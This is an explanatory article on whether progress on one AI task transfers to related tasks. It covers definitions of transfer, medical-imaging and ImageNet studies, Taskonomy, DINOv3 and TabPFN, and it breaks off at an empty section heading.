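# Whether progress on one AI task transfers to related tasks, and why transfer is strongest within a modality

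## What it means for progress on one task to transfer to another

In machine learning, transfer means using what a system learned on one task to learn or perform another. In medical imaging, for example, labelled scans are scarce because labelling each one takes a specialist's time, while labelled photographs of everyday objects are plentiful on the web. Engineers therefore often start with a neural network that can already name the objects in everyday photographs and train it further on scans. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach with networks trained on as many as 300 million web images. On mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions, these networks could match a standard model using between 30 and 60 per cent of the medical training data.

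The question also matters outside hospitals. People who forecast AI progress or test models for dangerous abilities can measure only some tasks and have to infer performance on the rest. How far they can trust those inferences depends on whether and how improvement on the measured tasks carries over to the others.

### Tasks, modalities and stages of training

A task is a defined job with inputs, outputs and a measure of success, such as labelling photographs, measured by the share of correct labels. The source task is the one a model trains or improves on, and the target task is the one where researchers look for an effect. A modality is the kind of data a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or audio. Naming objects and finding tumours in images are different tasks within one modality. Modalities are coarse categories, though. Mustafa and colleagues point out that snapshots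 of skin look much like ordinary photographs, while X-rays and mammograms come from specialist equipment and have very different low-level statistics.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to reduce the model's error, or loss. Pre-training is a first stage of training on broad data. Engineers can reuse the resulting pre-trained model for many tasks. Fine-tuning is further training on data for a particular task, and it may change only a small part of the network. *Transfer Learning in Breast Cancer Diagnoses via Ultrasound Imaging* describes a popular method in which engineers replace the network's last layer with a new one and train only that layer, while the older layers stay fixed and extract visual features. Mustafa and colleagues also train the older layers.

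Language models commonly undergo two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The base model is the model before the further training under study.

### Inductive transfer and domain adaptation

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) describes the goal of inductive transfer as using additional sources of information to improve learning on the current task. Transfer can improve accuracy with the same number of training examples, or achieve the same accuracy with fewer.

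Caruana's own method trained several tasks at once. Four separate networks, each trained on a different task from the same inputs, can't share what they learn. Caruana merged them into a single network with four outputs and a shared hidden layer, the intermediate stage where a network builds up features of its input. Features learned for one task are then available to the others. In one experiment, the main task was to choose a steering direction from a simulated image of a road, a single line of 32 pixels. The joint network also learned to predict eight other quantities, including the position of the road's left edge and whether the road had one lane or two. It trained on the same images as the single-task networks, with more labels for each image, and it steered more accurately.

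Caruana attributed the benefit to several mechanisms. If two tasks depend on the same feature and their labels contain independent noise, training on both averages out some of the noise, much as a larger sample would. If a feature is hard to learn from one task's labels but easy to learn from another's, a network trained on both tasks learns it from the second and can use it for the first.

The extra outputs might have helped for reasons other than transfer. For instance, they add noise to training, which sometimes improves a network's performance on new data. Caruana therefore shuffled the extra labels at random among the training examples, which preserved their overall distribution but destroyed their connection with the main task. Performance dropped to about the level of the single-task networks. This control is better evidence of transfer than a higher score alone, because it links the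 gain to the content of the other tasks.

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) defines transfer in terms of domains and tasks. A domain is a pair {X, P(X)}, where X is the space of possible inputs and P(X) is the probability distribution over them. A task is a pair {Y, P(Y|X)}, where Y is the set of possible labels and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source domain and source task to improve prediction on a target, where the domains or the tasks differ. It is inductive when the tasks differ, whether or not the domains do, and it then requires some labelled examples of the target task. For example, going from the names of household objects to "malignant" and "benign" is inductive transfer because the two sets of labels differ.

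In domain adaptation, the task stays the same and the data change. A network trained to find cancer in British mammograms has the same task when given American ones, but the patients differ in age, ethnicity and cancer rate, and the two countries screen differently. Pan and Yang classify domain adaptation as transductive transfer, in which the source domain has labelled data and the target domain has only unlabelled data. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, studied a related problem, in which a new clinic can supply a few labels of its own. Across six medical tasks, their method matched a strong baseline in new clinical settings with at most a third of the retraining data. Because the diagnosis stays the same between clinics, this result is weak evidence on whether skill at one diagnosis carries over to another.

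The line between a new task and new data is harder to draw in practice than in the definitions. Because P(Y|X) is part of the task, a clinic whose doctors would label the same image differently has, strictly speaking, a different task, even if its list of diagnoses is identical. Pan and Yang discuss TrAdaBoost under inductive transfer, even though the method assumes the same features and labels in both domains. A forecaster can usually just ask whether the model faced a new job or the old job on unfamiliar data.

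### Weights, methods and common inputs

Caruana's four disconnected networks could not draw on what one another had learned, but all four used the same learning algorithm, so a better algorithm could have improved every one of them. Progress on one task can evidently accompany progress on another without any learned knowledge passing between them, a possibility the formal definitions leave aside. Progress can transfer between tasks in three ways.

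Reusing weights means that one trained model serves both tasks, as when engineers adapt a network trained on photographs to mammograms. Reusing methods means that engineers take an architecture (the layout of a network's layers and connections) or a training technique that worked on one task and use it to train a new model for another. When the tasks have common inputs, more compute, data and money improve performance on each task independently.

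Reusing weights and reusing methods both transfer progress, because the gain on the target task depends on work done for the source task. Pan and Yang's definition fits reused weights better, since an architecture alone contains nothing learned from the source data. Gains that two tasks share only because of common inputs, such as compute or budget, are not transfer. Progress has transferred if the target task would have done worse without the work on the source task, given the same compute, target data and budget.

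Medical imaging models usually borrow both an architecture and its weights, which makes it hard to tell which of them helps. *Transfusion* (2019) found that starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, did not significantly improve performance on two large medical tasks. Smaller and simpler networks did about as well as the standard ones, so the borrowed architectures added little too. *CheXtransfer* (2021) then compared 16 architectures on chest X-rays. Pre-training did not help four of them, including the two standard designs behind the earlier result, but it did help the other twelve. The earlier finding was therefore replicated for those two designs but did not hold for most of the architectures tested. The amount of target data also matters. Mustafa and colleagues note that the largest network in *Transfusion* did benefit from pre-training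 in a simulated shortage of medical images.

Correlated scores on different tasks do not by themselves prove transfer, because common inputs can raise them all. The introduction to *Scaling Laws for Transfer* by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) names algorithms, compute and data as the factors that drive AI progress. It also lists three systems that each learned from scratch: OpenAI Five from over 10,000 years' worth of the video game Dota, AlphaZero from 140 million games of Go, and GPT-3 from a significant fraction of the internet. Cheaper computing would have helped the builders of all three, so their results could have improved together even though no system reused another's weights.

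An observer can infer different things from each channel. If the weights are shared, the model that improved on the source task may already have the target ability, so an evaluator has reason to test for it immediately. If the method is shared, there is more warning, because someone still has to gather data for the target task and train a model. If common inputs explain the pattern, spending and computing capacity are better indicators than progress on the source task.

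### Measuring transfer

The simplest measurement is a subtraction:

transfer gain = target score after source training − target score of the base model

A gain above zero is positive transfer and a gain below zero is negative transfer. Where the measure is an error, so that lower is better, the signs reverse. (The Transferability Index, which researchers use for mathematics training, builds on this by comparing the gain on other tasks with the gain on mathematics itself.)

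Caruana's experiments give small examples of both positive and negative transfer. They have no earlier base model, so the baseline is a network that learned only the target task. On steering, the best single-task network had an error of 0.069, and the joint network had an error of 0.058. This is positive transfer, since the error fell by 0.011, or about 16 per cent.

A possible example of negative transfer comes from a robot that had to predict what its sonar and camera would register after it had moved 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres. At 1 metre, a network trained only for that distance had an error of 0.074, while a network trained jointly on all four distances had an error of 0.076. This 2.7 per cent increase was not statistically significant. At 8 metres, the joint network reduced the error from 0.183 to 0.165. An average over the four distances would have hidden the possible loss at 1 metre. Caruana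 conjectured that joint training may help harder tasks most, possibly at the expense of easier ones, because harder tasks have more room to improve.

The other basic way to measure transfer is by how much target data it saves. Hernandez and colleagues trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pre-training on ordinary text. For each pre-trained model, they calculated the "effective data transferred", which is the additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. In their example, a model with 40 million parameters (weights) was pre-trained on text and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The effective data transferred was roughly 1,000 times the Python it had received, or about 300 million characters.

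Where target data were scarce, a simple formula described the results well:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Because α is far below 1, the advantage shrinks as target data accumulate. Ten times as much Python data multiplies D_T by only 10^0.18, about 1.5, so the ratio of transferred data to real data falls by a factor of about 6.6. The fit is approximate, and for the 40-million-parameter example it gives a ratio closer to 500 than to 1,000.

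The saving can also be negative. When the smallest models in the study had plenty of Python, they did worse after pre-training on text than when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, the idea being that pre-training leaves the weights in a state that fine-tuning has trouble recovering from. They did not investigate whether more careful tuning would have prevented it. Transfer between the same source and target can therefore go from positive to negative as target data become abundant, at least in small models. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) also describes a limit on the benefit of pre-training, the transfer gap, which it loosely defines as the most that pre-training could contribute if pre-training data were unlimited. Estimating this limit helps a developer decide whether to collect more target data or extend pre-training.

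How much transfer a result shows depends on the baseline. Mustafa and colleagues' figure of 30 to 60 per cent comes from a comparison with a model already pre-trained on ImageNet, not one trained from scratch. It therefore measures what a newer design and larger-scale pre-training add to ordinary pre-training. The baseline also matters for TANGERINE, a model for lung-cancer screening. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) reports that on one dataset TANGERINE, with a tenth of the fine-tuning data, beat every comparison model trained on all of it. Those models included other foundation models, which had broad pre-training of their own.

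What went into the source training also matters. Azizi and colleagues added a stage of training on unlabelled medical images between training on photographs and training for diagnosis, so their whole saving can't be attributed to the photographs. Even a collection of ordinary text may contain a little Python, and Hernandez and colleagues devote an appendix to this concern.

These measurements don't establish whether progress will transfer between two tasks that nobody has tried together. Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python and leave open whether their formula would hold for a broad range of other pairs. Pan and Yang list avoiding negative transfer among the field's open problems. Caruana thought there might never be a theory of relatedness that reliably predicts which tasks will help or hurt one another, so he advised testing the method on each problem.

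## Image recognition and other vision tasks

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that also serves as a benchmark. A network labels each picture with one of 1,000 categories, and its accuracy is the share of pictures for which its top-ranked label is correct. Before 2012, most image software relied on visual features that engineers designed by hand. That year, a neural network called AlexNet beat every earlier method on ImageNet using features it had learned from the photographs.

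Researchers soon found that such features were useful for other tasks. They fed new images into a network trained on ImageNet, took the numbers from one of its later layers and gave them to a simple classifier. This could outperform hand-designed features even on tasks very unlike naming objects. ImageNet networks also became a starting point for object detectors and other vision systems. Many assumed that a network that did better on ImageNet would also do better on other vision tasks, and Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested this in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018).

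### Frozen features and full fine-tuning

Suppose an engineer has 2,000 labelled photographs of flowers and a network trained on ImageNet. With frozen features, the engineer trains only a new last layer, as in the breast-ultrasound method described earlier. The existing layers turn each photograph into a list of numbers, its features, and the new layer learns to predict the species from them. Because the existing layers never change, passing a photograph through them once can supply features for any number of tasks.

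In full fine-tuning, the engineer also trains the older layers on the flower photographs, so the features adapt to flowers. This usually gives better results. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, it beat frozen features in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. But it takes more computation and produces a separate network for each task. Frozen features are a stricter test of transfer, because a simple classifier can succeed only if the source training left the necessary information in an easily usable form.

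Kornblith and colleagues compared both approaches with training the same architectures from scratch on the target images. Training from scratch reuses no weights, so any advantage of a better ImageNet architecture comes from reusing the method.

### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor

Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6 to 80.8 per cent on 12 other image datasets, including foods, birds, cars, aircraft, pets and textures. An extra percentage point means more at 98 per cent accuracy than at 50, so they converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before averaging over the datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and this average was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with full fine-tuning.

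When the networks were trained from scratch, the correlation fell to 0.55. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets, but on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images it was 0.29 and not statistically significant. Without ImageNet weights, better architectures therefore helped mainly when the target task had plenty of training data.

Pre-training hardly helped on two of the datasets, cars and aircraft. For the best network on these tasks, it raised accuracy from 92.7 to 93.3 per cent on cars and from 88.8 to 89.0 per cent on aircraft. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than the car dataset does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into 10 broad types, while the car dataset distinguishes 196 combinations of make, model and year. Pre-training on similar pictures was not enough when the labels did not require the distinctions needed for the target task. Pre-training still saved time.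 Across the datasets, fine-tuned networks came close to their best performance in about a seventeenth of the training steps that networks starting from scratch needed.

The correlation of 0.99 also depends on how developers train the networks. Kornblith and colleagues retrained all 16 with the same settings. When they instead used other developers' published networks without retraining them, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to a few common training choices, such as label smoothing, which softens the target labels to make the network less confident. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they could damage the frozen features about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. They affected fine-tuning much less. Someone comparing published models by their ImageNet scores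 usually can't control for these choices.

All 12 target datasets in that study contained web images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 per cent, and searched extensively for good training settings. Over the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the six datasets. The relationship was much weaker among networks above 70 per cent, roughly the earlier study's range. The table gives the results for those networks, with all target measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

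| Target task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Target points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap images | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A flat line may mean that a task has no room for improvement. This is probably true of the satellite images, where every network above 60 per cent on ImageNet scored over 98.5 per cent. Scores for eye damage could still improve, but newer ImageNet architectures didn't improve them. Fang and colleagues obtained better scores by using larger images, extra data and more varied alterations of the training images. With those changes, the 50-layer version of a standard network scored 0.896 on a measure of agreement with clinicians' grades,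 and the 152-layer version scored 0.890. The top entry in a public competition on the same task had reached 0.936.

Fang and colleagues considered several explanations for the disagreement with the earlier study. Their procedure was not the cause, because they reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10, one of the earlier study's datasets. The number of categories is also an unlikely cause, because CIFAR-10 has only ten. The training sets in the two studies were of similar size, and network size did not predict success.

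The source of the images may matter most in determining whether better ImageNet networks also do better on another dataset. A large network trained on web photographs has probably been trained on pictures similar to those in any other web collection, but not necessarily on anything like microscope slides or retinal scans. Consistent with this, the six practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets on a standard statistical measure of the distance between image collections. The explanation remains a conjecture, and two of the results fit it poorly. Better ImageNet networks helped most on the protein images, which look nothing like ImageNet, and very little on the cassava images, which are ordinary photographs of leaves.

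All 19 networks had ImageNet pre-training, so the flat lines show that newer architectures added little to it, not that pre-training is useless. Changing the pre-training data sometimes helped. With the architecture held fixed, CLIP, a model trained on a more diverse collection of images paired with text, did better than ImageNet pre-training on the camera-trap, protein and cassava tasks. Fang and colleagues also found that adding a network's average score on the other practical datasets predicted its score on a given one better than ImageNet accuracy alone. The satellite dataset was again the exception. Results on a handful of other practical tasks are therefore a useful addition to ImageNet accuracy when forecasting performance on a new one.

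### Transfer among 26 tasks on the same images

Both studies looked only at assigning images to categories. Other vision tasks include estimating the distance to each point in a scene, finding edges and working out how a camera moved. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) measured transfer among 26 varied tasks. The team assembled 4 million images of the interiors of about 600 buildings and gave every image a label for every task, so differences in transfer could not come from differences in the images.

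The researchers first trained a separate network for each task. Each network had an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an answer. The encoders all had the same architecture. Then they froze each encoder and trained a small "readout" network to perform a different task from its features. The readout had only two layers and learned from at most 16,000 images, compared with 120,000 for the original networks, so it could do well only if the features already contained most of what the new task required.

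The errors on different tasks were not directly comparable, because an error in depth and an error in naming a room are on different scales. Zamir and colleagues therefore compared sources in pairs. For a given target task, they counted how often features from source i produced a better answer than features from source j, and calculated a ratio:

w_ij = (share of test images on which i does better) / (share on which j does better)

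A source that does better than another on 80 per cent of the images has a ratio of 4 (80 to 20). For each target, the researchers combined all the ratios into a single score for each source by taking the principal eigenvector of the ratio matrix, a standard method for turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The scores for all the targets formed the table of transfer.

In the last step, an optimisation program used the table to plan training under a limited labelling budget. It chose which tasks to train in full and which source, or combination of sources, should supply features for each of the others. For a set of 10 tasks, this required about two-thirds fewer labelled examples than training each task separately, with nearly the same performance. Plans that picked sources at random did much worse, so the saving depended on choosing suitable source tasks.

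Building the table took about 3,000 readout networks and nearly 48,000 hours of processor time. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) proposed a method that needs less computation because it compares the features of the trained networks directly, without training any readouts.

Transfer between two tasks can be stronger in one direction than in the other, and a single measure of how similar the tasks are would not capture this difference. For example, features from a network trained to predict surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, were more useful for predicting depth than depth features were for predicting normals. This was unexpected because normals can be calculated from a depth map by differentiation.

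Zamir and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how useful their features were for other tasks, which produced four groups they describe as 2D, 3D, low-dimensional geometric and semantic. The groups follow the content of the scene more than the form of the output. For instance, edge detection and depth estimation both produce a value for every pixel, but edges are patterns in the flat image, while depth describes the shape of the room. The form of the output may still matter somewhat. Finding vanishing points, like estimating depth, is about the geometry of the scene, but it produces a few numbers instead of a value for every pixel.

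These results come from indoor scenes and one family of networks. The researchers also fine-tuned their networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The ranking of source tasks from the indoor images agreed fairly well with performance on these two datasets, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86.

### What one frozen model can now do

Zamir and colleagues' networks all learned their features from labels for particular tasks. More recent vision models can learn without labels, through self-supervised training. The training task is made from the images themselves, for example by hiding part of a picture and having the network fill it in. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe such a model from Meta in *DINOv3*. It has about 7 billion parameters and is a vision transformer, an architecture adapted from language processing. They froze its weights and either trained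 a separate output module for each task or compared the features directly without further training.

| Task and measure | Frozen DINOv3 | Strong competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects (COCO, higher is better) | 66.1 | 66.0, Perception Encoder (spatial version), fine-tuned |
| Labelling every pixel (ADE20k, higher is better) | 63.0 | 63.0, ONE-PEACE, fine-tuned |
| Estimating depth (NYUv2, error) | 4.3 | 4.4, Depth Anything V2, fine-tuned |
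| Tracking objects in video (DAVIS, higher is better) | 83.3 | 81.4, AM-RADIO |
| Finding the same artwork (Met, higher is better) | 55.4 | 44.6, DINOv2 |
| Naming objects (ImageNet, accuracy) | 88.4 | 89.3, Perception Encoder (core version) |
| Recognising motion in video (Something-Something V2, accuracy) | 70.8 | 75.4, V-JEPA 2 |
| Estimating tree height (Open-Canopy, error) | 2.17 | 2.02, DINOv3 trained on satellite images |

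Object detection, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation used to require a network fine-tuned for each task, but DINOv3, a single frozen network, matches or slightly outperforms these specialised networks. The comparison has limits because DINOv3 is considerably larger than the competing detection and segmentation networks, and its output modules were trained on additional labelled datasets. Those modules are also large, with 100 million parameters for detection and 927 million for segmentation. With only a linear layer on top of the frozen network, the segmentation score was 55.9.

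Specialised training still has an advantage in some areas. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, is better at recognising actions that depend on motion than DINOv3, which extracts features from each frame separately. Models trained on images paired with text still lead on some classification tasks and on matching pictures to captions. Siméoni and colleagues also used their method to train a second model on 493 million satellite images. It beat the web-trained model at estimating a physical quantity, tree height, but the web-trained model averaged slightly higher on a broader set of satellite tasks, in both classification (81.6 against 81.1) and segmentation (75.9 against 75.0).

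The results also suggest that progress on a general-purpose image model can carry over to systems built on it. Siméoni and colleagues replaced the DINOv2 model in an existing system for reconstructing 3D scenes with a DINOv3 model of the same size. With minor adjustments to the training, the system improved on all three tasks they tested, including a rise from 85.3 to 86.3 on one measure of how well it estimates camera position. They fine-tuned the image model, so this isn't a test of frozen features. But the rest of the system stayed largely the same, so the result is fairly direct evidence that the better image model caused the gain.

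ImageNet accuracy would have been a poor guide to much of this progress. The core version of Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, scored 89.3 per cent on ImageNet with frozen features but only 38.9 on segmentation with a linear layer. Franca, a self-supervised model, scored 84.8 per cent on ImageNet and 46.3 on segmentation, so ranking the two by ImageNet accuracy would have given the wrong order for segmentation. These models differ in training methods, data and architecture, so the result doesn't contradict Kornblith and colleagues, who held the training settings fixed and tested only classification.

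Within one model, progress on recognising whole images can come at the expense of tasks that rely on local detail, such as segmentation. Siméoni and colleagues found that during long training runs with large networks, features for individual parts of an image deteriorated while the model kept improving at recognising whole images. They added a training stage, called Gram anchoring, to repair the local features.

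Other researchers have used frozen DINOv3 networks for specialist work. *SegDINO* (2025) trains a small decoder on top of one to outline structures in medical and ordinary images, and *DWFF-Net* (2025) uses one to map habitats on farmland. *DWFF-Net* keeps the network frozen partly because specialist satellite datasets are small, and training all the weights on them risks overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does worse on new ones. As late as September 2026, *RootQuantV2* used DINOv3 to estimate the length and surface area of plant roots, and unfreezing the top layers did not improve its performance.

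### When reuse succeeds

These comparisons show that reuse often works, but in real images it is hard to measure how closely the source and target tasks are related. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) constructed tasks whose relatedness they could control. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who trains a network for her task, and another, Bob, who reuses it for his.

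In the simplest version, Alice's label depends on one feature of the input, x₁, and Bob's on another, x₂. Alice's network computes a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the two features are uncorrelated, training gives x₂ a weight of zero, and the network is useless to Bob. As the correlation approaches 1, the weights become equal because x₂ also helps predict Alice's label, so Bob benefits from what the network learned for Alice's task. A strong negative correlation also helps Bob if he retrains the last layer to reverse the sign.

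The larger experiments used images of two digits side by side. Alice's network learned to name the left digit, and Bob's task was to name the right one. Mohamud and Brink varied how strongly the two labels were correlated. When Bob froze Alice's network and trained only a new last layer, his accuracy rose steadily with the correlation. Retraining more layers also helped, particularly when the correlation was low. Mohamud and Brink suggest using this as a diagnostic for whether two tasks are closely related. They probably are if retraining the last layer is enough, and probably aren't if performance collapses unless earlier layers are retrained too.

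Even with no correlation, Bob did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In one test, Alice's network started with zero weights on Bob's half of the image, and he still reached between 19 and 69 per cent, depending on the digit images. Training had changed those weights slightly, which let some information about his digit through. A score above chance on a new task is therefore weak evidence that the source task taught the network anything relevant. In tests with real photographs, reuse again seemed to work better when the tasks were related in meaning or context, although the researchers could only judge, not measure, how related they were.

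Caruana doubted that there would ever be a general theory of which tasks help one another. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, offer a partial one for classification. They compare the target with a reference task on which the performance of the pre-trained model is known, and prove an upper limit on the target loss:

target loss ≤ weighted reference loss + label mismatch + τ · feature mismatch

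The first term is the loss on the reference task, with more weight on the categories most relevant to the target task. If the target task is telling cats from dogs, for example, lions and wolves might get more weight than bees. Label mismatch measures how uncertain the target label remains once the reference label is known. Feature mismatch is the distance between the two sets of features after the best simple adjustment. τ limits how quickly the loss can change as the features change.

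In experiments on images and text, target tasks closer to the reference task had lower losses, as expected from the formula. The measure also helped choose among pre-trained models without fully training each one on the target task. Since the formula gives only an upper limit, a high value doesn't rule out good transfer. Mehra and colleagues can estimate relatedness without target labels, but they still need example inputs from the target task, so a forecaster can't use the method for a task with no data.

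## Classification and regression methods shared across images, text and tables

Most of the vision results are about reusing trained weights. Methods could in principle transfer more widely than weights, because a training procedure that works on photographs may also work on bank records.

An algorithm family is a group of methods that predict the same kind of output. Classification methods predict a category, such as the animal in a photograph or whether a borrower will default. Regression methods predict a number, such as the price of a house.

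### What two tasks in one family share

A photo classifier and a loan-default classifier can have the same kind of output layer. It gives each category k a score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

They can also have the same loss, cross-entropy. For one example whose correct category is c, it is

cross-entropy = −log p_c

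Suppose a borrower defaults. The cross-entropy loss is 0.22 if the lender's network had given default a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it had given only 0.1. The loss for a picture of a zebra is calculated the same way, from the probability an image network gave to "zebra".

A regression network usually ends in a layer that produces a single number, ŷ. The loss is usually the squared error, (y − ŷ)², where y is the true value. If house prices are measured in thousands of pounds, a prediction that is 10 too high has a loss of 100 and one that is 30 too high has a loss of 900, so large errors have the most influence on training.

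The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Common optimisers such as Adam need only the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. The same optimiser can therefore be used for both classification and regression, on any kind of data.

None of this requires shared features. The photo classifier may learn to detect stripes, and the loan classifier may learn that heavy debt relative to income is a bad sign. Neither can use what the other has learned, but a better optimiser could improve both, as with Caruana's separate networks. Even within one modality, the form of the output is a poor guide to which features two tasks share, since Zamir and colleagues' groups of vision tasks matched the content of the scene more closely than the form of the output.

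### From a price to a yes-or-no answer

Classification and regression tasks sometimes concern the same quantity. A forecast that a house will sell for £310,000 also implies that the price will exceed £300,000. But even a good classifier for whether the price will exceed £300,000 may not help estimate the price, because a "yes" is compatible with both £301,000 and £900,000.

The forecast can also give the wrong answer about whether the house will sell for more than £300,000. Squared error is lowest, on average, when the model predicts the mean of the possible prices. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the house sells for £280,000 and a 40 per cent chance that it sells for £355,000. The best forecast by squared error is then £310,000, even though the price will probably be below £300,000. A classifier trained on the yes-or-no question should answer "no".

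A model that predicts the whole distribution of prices avoids this problem because both answers follow from the distribution. One way to build such a model is to divide the price range into many narrow bands and train a classifier to choose among them. With enough bands, classification predicts the price almost as precisely as regression.

Still, a method that suits classification may not suit regression, even on the same images. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied activation functions, which a network applies to its intermediate values. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and the researchers used an algorithm to search for a better function for each dataset. On four collections of small images, the new functions hardly improved classification. The researchers then treated the same task as regression, training networks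 with squared error to predict each category's number and rounding the output to the nearest category. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary classification, but the new functions now clearly improved on ReLU.

They also helped on 16 classification tasks with tabular data, where they closed the usual gap between simple neural networks and decision trees. ReLU therefore seems well suited to classifying images, but less suited to regression on images or to classifying rows of a table. However, the networks in the image tests were small, and category numbers are an artificial target for regression. In one of the four collections, for example, the numbers stand for objects such as cats and lorries, which have no natural order.

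### One model for many tables

Weights are hard to reuse across tables. A word means roughly the same thing in different documents, but 0.3 may be an interest rate in one table and a chemical concentration in another. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with TabPFN, a model that learns how to learn from a table. TabPFN is a transformer, an architecture built around attention, in which each input item draws on the others in proportions that the network calculates.

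TabPFN's training data are artificial. A program draws a random causal graph, in which some variables determine others through randomly chosen functions. It feeds random noise through the graph and records the values of some variables as columns. It then picks one column as the target and hides its values in some rows. TabPFN learns to fill in the hidden values using the other rows as examples. Training each model took about 130 million of these tables and two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

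To use TabPFN, a lender supplies a table of past borrowers with known outcomes, along with the new applicants. Each cell attends to the other cells in its row, then to those in its column, and the model predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass without changing its weights. A chemist can use the same weights on a table of compounds. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reviews such models for lending, and *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies two recent versions of TabPFN to energetic materials.

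TabPFN blurs the distinction between reusing weights and reusing a method. A lender and a chemist who both use it share the same weights, but those weights contain a procedure for making predictions from tables and no facts about borrowers or compounds. Hollmann and colleagues therefore describe TabPFN as a learning algorithm that is itself learned.

The 2025 version had separate models for classification and regression, both trained with cross-entropy. For regression, Hollmann and colleagues divided the range of the target into 5,000 bands, each containing an equal share of the values in their synthetic data. The model gives a probability for every band. For a house, adding up the probabilities of the bands above £300,000 gives the probability that its price is above £300,000, which answers the yes-or-no question. Averaging over all the bands, weighted by their probabilities, gives a predicted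 price.

The team tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets. They rescaled the results on each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst scored 0. The table compares TabPFN with CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees.

| Task family | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
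| Regression | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds on a classification dataset and 4.8 seconds on a regression dataset, yet it beat every individual method that the researchers had tuned for four hours. Because the scores were rescaled, readers can tell from them which methods tend to win, but not how large the differences in accuracy are. Hollmann and colleagues recommended TabPFN for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and it could handle at most 10 categories. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to make a single prediction, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

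Later versions raised these limits but at first still used separate networks for classification and regression. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) had 18 layers for regression and 24 for classification. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from the model's developer, Prior Labs, handled up to a million rows and 160 categories, again with two separate networks.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced the next version in September, a single network for both classification and regression. The network takes the task type as an input, and only the output layer and the part that encodes the known answers differ between the two. For classification, the output layer compares a new row with the labelled rows and averages their labels, giving more weight to similar rows. For regression, it still predicts probabilities for a fixed set of bands. The network has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns.

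Joint training might produce transfer between classification and regression, as it did between Caruana's steering tasks. The release doesn't show whether it did, because Prior Labs also doubled the width of the main part of the network, changed how it encodes cells and revised the synthetic data. Prior Labs said it merged the two models to lower training costs and simplify the software. A fair test would compare the joint network with two separate ones that had all the other changes.

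In its developer's tests, the strongest variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables, and beat the best method outside this class of models in 96 per cent of comparisons. On a harder benchmark, carefully tuned groups of ordinary neural networks did better on very large tables. They also did better when the rows to predict came from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital, although part of that lead was due to the size of those tables. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods perform equally well.

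Progress on the basic model has also improved systems built on it. Swapping the new model into Prior Labs' system for databases of linked tables raised the system's score by nearly 90 points on a head-to-head rating scale. The new general model also beat a version of TabPFN-3 specialised for time-series forecasting, without any extra training for forecasting. These gains depend on reused weights, and all of them are on tabular data.

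### Both families as text

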